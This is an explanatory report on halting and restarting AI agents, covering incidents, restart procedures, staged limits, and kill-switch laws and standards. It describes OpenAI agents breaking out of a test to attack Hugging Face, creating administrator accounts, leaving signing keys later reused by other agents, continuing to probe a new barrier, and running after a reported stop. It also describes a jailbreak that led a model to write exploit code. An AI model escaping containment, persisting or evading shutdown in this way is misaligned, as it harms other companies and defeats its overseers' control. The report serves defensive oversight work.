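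Finally, the agents hadn't changed. Some ran on a model that was in training while the message board and internet access existed, so it may have learned to look for both, and rebuilding the repository couldn't change that. The failed attempts on 6 July showed that the new barrier blocked those requests, but also that something was still testing it.

OpenAI would have been justified in resuming if independent testers had spent several days attacking the rebuilt repository without finding a way out. It could also have resumed with the repository disconnected. The downside of waiting was probably modest, since the model responsible for most of the original attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. However, the company was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released.

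The public has learned a lot from an outside investigation about what the agents did, but less about the decision to restart. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that starts after the repairs.

OpenAI was much more cautious after it discovered the break-in. It first blocked all outgoing network access for its research workloads and removed the repository from that environment. It now approves each workload's return separately and plans to specify who may approve a restoration. The company reported on 23 July that everything using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

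### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A dispute over evidence can also delay a restart. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. The US government's order of 12 June to bar foreign nationals led the company to withdraw both versions from everyone.

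According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. This one amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied with the directive but argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

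Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the finding to researchers at Amazon, who got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

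The models came back in stages:

1. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
2. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on Fable 5.
3. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, while talks continued over wider access to Mythos 5.

The version with fewer safeguards returned first, to a small group of known users. A builder can likewise restore an agent to a few trained staff before making it available to customers.

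Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

Perez describes this as a sequenced return that depended on evidence, and says existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect such returns. The return did have stages and a technical fix, but nobody had published the conditions for it in advance, so it is unclear which evidence changed the government's mind. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a criterion too vague to test.

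The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar problem when deciding whether troubled plants could restart. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found that the commission's decisions appeared reasonable but that the commission needed criteria for making them. An agent's owner should write its criteria for resuming before the agent goes into service, when nobody yet has a reason to weaken them.

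A company whose agents ran on Fable 5 also had to manage a restart when the model returned on 1 July. The model now refused more requests, and the system passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent could therefore behave differently even if nobody had changed its program, so the company should have tested it again, as after any other change.

### Restarting many agents at once

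On 12 June 2025, a change to Google Cloud's usage policies triggered faulty code in Service Control, a system that checks requests to Google's services. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the code had been in place since 29 May, but no earlier change had made it run. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes, according to a fuller excerpt of the report on Ventrata's status page.

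Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central-1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Engineers had to slow the restart, and recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, a random wait that tends to grow after each failed attempt. This remedy also suits lease renewals.

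A fleet of agents can do the same to a login service. Suppose 1,000 agents restart at once and each makes 5 login requests, while the service can answer 50 a second. After 10 seconds, 4,500 requests are still waiting. If every agent then times out and resends its unanswered requests, the queue doubles to 9,000. Starting 5 agents a second instead would use only half the service's capacity, and the whole fleet would be running in under four minutes.

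Besides speed, another reason to restart in batches is that the original fault may still be there. If it is, restarting 10 agents first in a fleet of 1,000 exposes it in 1% of the fleet.

Even a single agent comes back to a backlog. The office agent normally changes about four customer records a minute, so a four-hour halt leaves 960 changes waiting. If it works at a steady 10 a minute while new work keeps arriving, the backlog shrinks by 6 a minute and clears in 2 hours and 40 minutes. The program that hands out the work has to set the pace, because an agent that took the whole queue at once would hit its limit of 15 changes a minute and stop again.

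### A restart procedure

The following steps suit an agent that stopped because of a real or suspected fault. Nobody should restart the agent until the first seven steps are complete.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone repairs anything, copy the logs, the conversation, the agent's files and, if the program is frozen, its memory. Keep the copies where the agent can't reach them.
2. **Establish the cause.** Find out why the agent misbehaved, and whether each alarm, trip and halt channel did what it should have.
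3. **Check memory and queued work.** Look for anything left behind that could bring the fault back.
4. **Reconcile half-done actions.** Compare the agent's log with the records of every service it used.
5. **Issue new credentials.** Leave the old ones revoked, and give the new ones only the permissions needed for the first stage of the return.
6. **Test the halt channel.** Stop a test copy of the agent with each channel in turn, within 24 hours of the restart.
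7. **Obtain sign-off.** The person who approves the restart should not gain from it.
8. **Return in stages.**

Memory needs particular care in step 3 because a restarted agent may continue from exactly where it stopped. If Summer Yue's agent had resumed from its compacted conversation, it would still have lacked her instruction to wait for approval. An agent's saved notes may also contain a false conclusion or instructions that an attacker planted in an email. It is usually safer to start a new conversation with the original instructions and copy over only the notes that a person has read.

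What an agent leaves behind can also help a different agent. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found a signing key and forging code that the earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. The check should therefore cover every place the agent could write to. The supervisor's list of suspended jobs is a good place to start, and each job should stay off unless someone approves it.

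For step 4, the payment agent's log and the bank's records can disagree in two ways.

| Agent's log | Bank's record | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment sent | Payment made | The action finished | Check that the payment was correct |
| Payment sent | No payment | The request failed or is still on its way | Look it up by its identifier before sending it again |
| Nothing | Payment made | Something acted outside the log | Halt the restart and investigate |
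| Nothing | No payment | The action never began | Return it to the queue |

The third row is the most serious because it may mean that a sub-agent is still working or that someone has altered the log. The people reconciling the records should finish before the agent resumes, since new payments would make the comparison harder.

Before step 5, staff should check again for accounts and keys that the agent made for itself. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

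An independent approver for step 7 is hard to find in a small company, where everyone gains from a working agent. A manager from another department or someone who represents the people the agent harmed may be independent enough. The approver should see the evidence for each step instead of a statement that the team has completed it. If a regulator or customer ordered the stop, they should also say in writing what they need to see.

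### Returning in stages

Each stage gives the agent a little more power, with a limit that would be too tight for normal work. These are possible stages for the office agent.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What stops it | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read mail and records, and list the actions it would take | Any attempt to pay or change a record | A person has checked the list, including cases like the one that went wrong |
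| Supervised | Act after a person approves each action | More than $500 in an hour or 6 changes in a minute | 299 correct actions in a row |
| Full | Work alone | At first $1,000 in an hour, then the usual $5,000 | The higher limit applies after a week without a fault |

In the read-only stage, a healthy agent has no reason to try to send a payment directly, so a single attempt is sufficient grounds for halting it. The credentials and the relay must enforce the read-only limit, rather than an instruction to the model.

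The figure of 299 approvals is calculated the same way as the 59 runs in a halt test, but for a fault that affects 1 action in 100 at random. At 20 seconds each, the approvals take a person about 100 minutes. Catching a fault that affects 1 action in 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours, so rarer faults have to be handled by limiting the harm they can do.

Many faults occur only under particular conditions, so the supervised stage has to recreate those of the original failure. Yue's agent worked for weeks on a small inbox and failed on a large one, and 299 more actions on the small inbox would not have revealed the fault. People also pay less attention after approving hundreds of correct actions. Mixing in a few deliberately wrong proposals will show whether they are still reading.

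Low limits make a backlog slower to clear. A four-hour halt would leave the office agent with 960 changes to work through. At 6 changes a minute, it would need eight hours to catch up, because new changes would keep arriving at 4 a minute. Staff should take the urgent changes out of the queue and make them by hand.

### The cost of staying down

Keeping an agent halted sometimes costs more than the expected loss from resuming it. Each extra hour of investigation costs $3,000 in late payments, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the fault recurring by enough to save more than $3,000 on average. The more a recurrence would cost, the smaller that reduction needs to be.

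| If the fault recurs | Loss | Reduction in the chance of recurrence that justifies an hour's wait |
|---|---|---|
| The halt fails for half an hour | $180,000 | 1.7 percentage points |
| The halt takes 6 minutes | $36,000 | 8.3 percentage points |
| A firm cap limits the loss to $1,000 | $1,000 | None is large enough |

Staged limits therefore catch faults early and also let the owner bring the agent back sooner, with less certainty about the cause. The agent must not be able to get around the cap, and the owner must count harm to other people as part of the loss. In OpenAI's case, a recurrence would have meant a break-in at another company, so even a small reduction in the risk would have justified several days' delay.

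A manual fallback also lowers the cost of keeping the agent halted. If staff can pay the most urgent invoices by hand and cut the cost of late payments to $5 a minute, an hour's investigation costs only $300. The team can then investigate more thoroughly, which is another reason to keep the fallback working.

### When nobody can find the cause

Some investigations end without a definite answer. Even at Salem, the NRC's consultants found several contributing causes that seemed to have combined, but they could not be certain because evidence had been lost. Dircks still judged the cause "sufficiently identified for restart", because the plant had replaced the suspect parts and would test the new ones much more often. The new parts had passed 25 tests at the factory and 10 more in the breakers. These results were encouraging but not conclusive, since a part that stuck 8% of the time would have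 about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 35 tests.

Rebuilding an agent on a clean machine, from a version that predates the fault, is the equivalent of fitting new parts. Replaying the original task on a test copy may reproduce the fault, but a model can respond differently each time, so a few replays without the fault prove little. Changing the model, the program and the instructions together may make the fault disappear, but makes the cause harder to find.

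If the cause is unknown, the agent should resume without the power it misused. For example, an agent that sent unexplained payments can still prepare invoices for a person to pay. Someone more senior than the usual approver should accept the remaining risk, as the general manager had to at Salem, and the approval should expire after a few weeks unless that person renews it. Extra logging during this time gives investigators more evidence if the fault returns. If the agent has a second unexplained failure, it should stay out of service until someone can explain it.

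### After a false alarm

A false alarm deserves a quicker route back. If every mistaken stop leads to a week of reviews, people will hesitate to press the button. The officer on duty should be able to restart the agent alone in about 10 minutes, after three checks:

- There is a specific harmless explanation for the alarm, and outside records support it.
- The halt has left no action half done.
- The stop control is ready to use again.

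People will be tempted to skip the first check, which is to explain the alarm. At Salem, some operators doubted a genuine alarm partly because neighbouring panels had given trouble before. The explanation should identify what set off the alarm, such as "the accounts department released 40 invoices at 9:00, and all 40 match the bank's records". "We found nothing wrong" is not enough. If the officer can't explain the alarm within 10 minutes, the agent should stay halted and go through the full procedure.

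## What laws and standards require of a stop function

A company that tests its halt channel monthly and writes its restart conditions in advance does more than any current AI law requires. The most detailed rules for stopping come from standards for factory machines and chemical plants. The table lists the main AI rules and proposals a reviewer is likely to encounter.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
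|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider builds in a stop button or similar procedure |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Same dates | The deployer suspends use if it sees a risk |
| Korea, Article 60 of the informatization act | In force | Operators activate an emergency shutdown when an agency asks |
| Vietnam, Article 12 of the AI law | In force, with extra time for older systems | Providers fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident |
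| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Bill, not enacted | Large developers keep four ways to stop their systems |
| California executive order | In force, but asks only for recommendations | Nothing yet |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Perez notes that the provider must also assess these oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. A reviewer can ask for both documents. The Act sets no time limit for the halt, and a button that stopped the model but left queued jobs running could arguably satisfy the wording.

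Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system against the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find risks the instructions miss. The authority can order a recall, which may include disabling the system, but has no power to press the stop button itself.

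A deployer can also become a provider unintentionally, by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. It then takes on the Article 14 duty, even if another company still runs the model. The original provider must give it technical access, but mainly for proving compliance, so a company should secure access to the stop controls before rebranding an agent.

Both duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's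 *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates cover both providers and deployers.

The office agent from the earlier examples probably falls outside Annex III because it only reads mail, updates records and pays invoices. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to screen job applicants. The warehouse robots come under the EU's machinery regulation instead. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the reforms removed machinery from direct application of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the European Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the machinery regulation, and those additions should apply by 2 August 2028.

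### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has contained an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency may order developers, providers or users to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Those who receive the order must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use one that it was never required to build.

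A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to monitor for safety accidents and respond to them. The minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Neither law makes a single agency responsible for emergencies, and Perez doubts that the older power would work during one.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. Systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authorities can still request a suspension if they find a risk of serious harm. Perez thinks this law assigns responsibility for stopping AI more completely than any other country's.

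### Forty instruments, seven binding requirements

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards, company policies and international commitments. Seven contain binding stop requirements: the EU Act, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law, two sets of Chinese rules and a California law on labelling AI content. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running.

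The others act on a service or its use. Under the Californian law, for example, a provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

None of the seven instruments fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The closest to a rule on preservation is a Chinese requirement that a company store the relevant records when it restricts or stops a human-like chatbot because of a major security threat. No instrument in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, which are among the places where someone can halt an agent.

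The survey leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, so its count may understate a regulator's power over a robotaxi. The survey also treats voluntary guidance as non-binding, but a customer can make it binding by putting it in a contract. One example of such guidance is the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, which calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system.

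### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's incident study used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified the same 1,400 incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then resolved their disagreements, mostly by written rules, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

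| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical switch in the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

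For agents the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. But 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, which is too few to show what an office agent usually lacks.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. This measure tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification in 5.

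Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as lacking authority, which raises that total. Perez also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already over. In 2016 a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, so this incident appears in the table under "nothing". Because the database also misses unreported stops, the 80% figure can't show how often halt channels fail.

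### The US bill and California's order

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The draft text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers companies that offer AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A business that only uses an agent in its office would have no duties under the bill.

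A covered company would have to be able to stop its model producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". These include:

- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- hiding a capability or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
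- a loss of control over the system

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use any of the four controls. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity data, warn users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check that it had. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill's definition excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill does not cover that attack, which preceded the bill. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers was no longer a test. Clearer wording would settle the question before an emergency.

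The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. By early October it had at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Feldgoise and colleagues still described the American measures as proposals on 12 November. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, describes two further bills from September, one that would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents and another called the AI Emergency Button Act.

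California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September. It gave two agencies until 16 November to recommend how state law could require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). They were also to propose wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of its AI. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four outside advisers and limits the kill switch proposal to frontier models, the most capable ones. The order does not yet require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

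In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control. The bill would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Should governments be able to order a stop?

One argument for such a power is that companies have reasons not to stop their own systems. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a shutdown hurts a company's competitiveness and disrupts its operations, and that incentives discourage using a kill switch even when it is easy to build.

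Lieu argues that the government already stops AI systems but has to improvise. Its June order to Anthropic used an export control, with no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

A government could also coordinate companies that would not otherwise act together. Perez cites the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

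Critics question whether an order would work. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still depend on companies to cooperate. Large fines would help if a company were reluctant to comply, but not if it had lost track of its agents, as OpenAI did in July. Feldgoise and colleagues note that officials would also need to know where the incident began and how to verify the result.

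McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses around the world, so a mistaken order could do widespread damage. Under the US bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order would stay in force while the request was pending, and five days without a decision would count as a refusal. The company could then only ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Perez says the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming.

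These objections count more against the bill's terms than against giving the government any power to stop AI. Perez proposes that an order state its reasons, expire soon unless officials show it is still necessary, and specify the conditions for resumption. Affected companies should also get a prompt review. These requirements would make a mistaken or abusive order easier to correct, although the government would still need enough technical knowledge to issue a good one.

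Even a well-designed government power to halt agents would be too slow for many faults. The payment agent, causing $6,000 of damage a minute, would take more than 11 days to reach the bill's $100 million damage threshold. The operator therefore needs its own halt channel whether or not the government has one.

### What machinery and process-plant standards add

AI laws mostly require that a means of stopping exist, whereas engineering standards, such as ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 for machines, specify how it must perform. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety shutdown systems in process plants, requires engineers to specify in writing each shutdown function's safe state, response time, test interval, and rules for resets and bypasses.

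An agent's operator could adopt the following clauses now. The wording on the right adapts them to the office agent.

| Clause | Standard | Wording for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency stop overrides all other functions | ISO 13850 | No task, setting or message can delay or cancel a stop |
| Releasing the stop does not restart the machine | ISO 13850 | Reset and restart need separate commands |
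| The risk determines the type of stop | IEC 60204-1 | An ordinary fault allows 10 seconds for cleanup, a suspected intrusion none |
| Each function has a defined safe state | IEC 61511 | Payments are blocked and no record is half changed |
| Each function has a required response time | IEC 61511 | The relay forwards no payment more than 15 seconds after the signal |
| Each function has a reliability target and a test interval | IEC 61511 | The channel fails in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies, and staff test it monthly |
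| Bypasses follow written rules | IEC 61511 | Every override has a named owner and expires the same day |

Process engineers set reliability targets using safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times that someone needs it, and a SIL 2 function between once in 100 and once in 1,000. The earlier pair of channels, which fail together once in 925 attempts, would meet the SIL 2 target. But the engineer fails to start them in 5% of emergencies, and including those failures lowers the whole arrangement to SIL 1. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a quoted failure rate includes human failures. The operator can't claim certification from these figures alone, because the standards also govern how engineers design and verify the equipment.

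Engineering standards work best when one company controls the whole machine, but an agent may depend on several suppliers. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers about information and technical access. Perez notes that the Act does not specify what providers and suppliers owe one another when the system has to stop.

An operator can fill that gap by contract. Each supplier's contract should state who answers an emergency call, how quickly they will cut the agent off, which logs they will keep and who must approve before the agent resumes. If a supplier won't commit to a time limit, the reviewer should judge the halt channel as though that supplier's switch did not exist.
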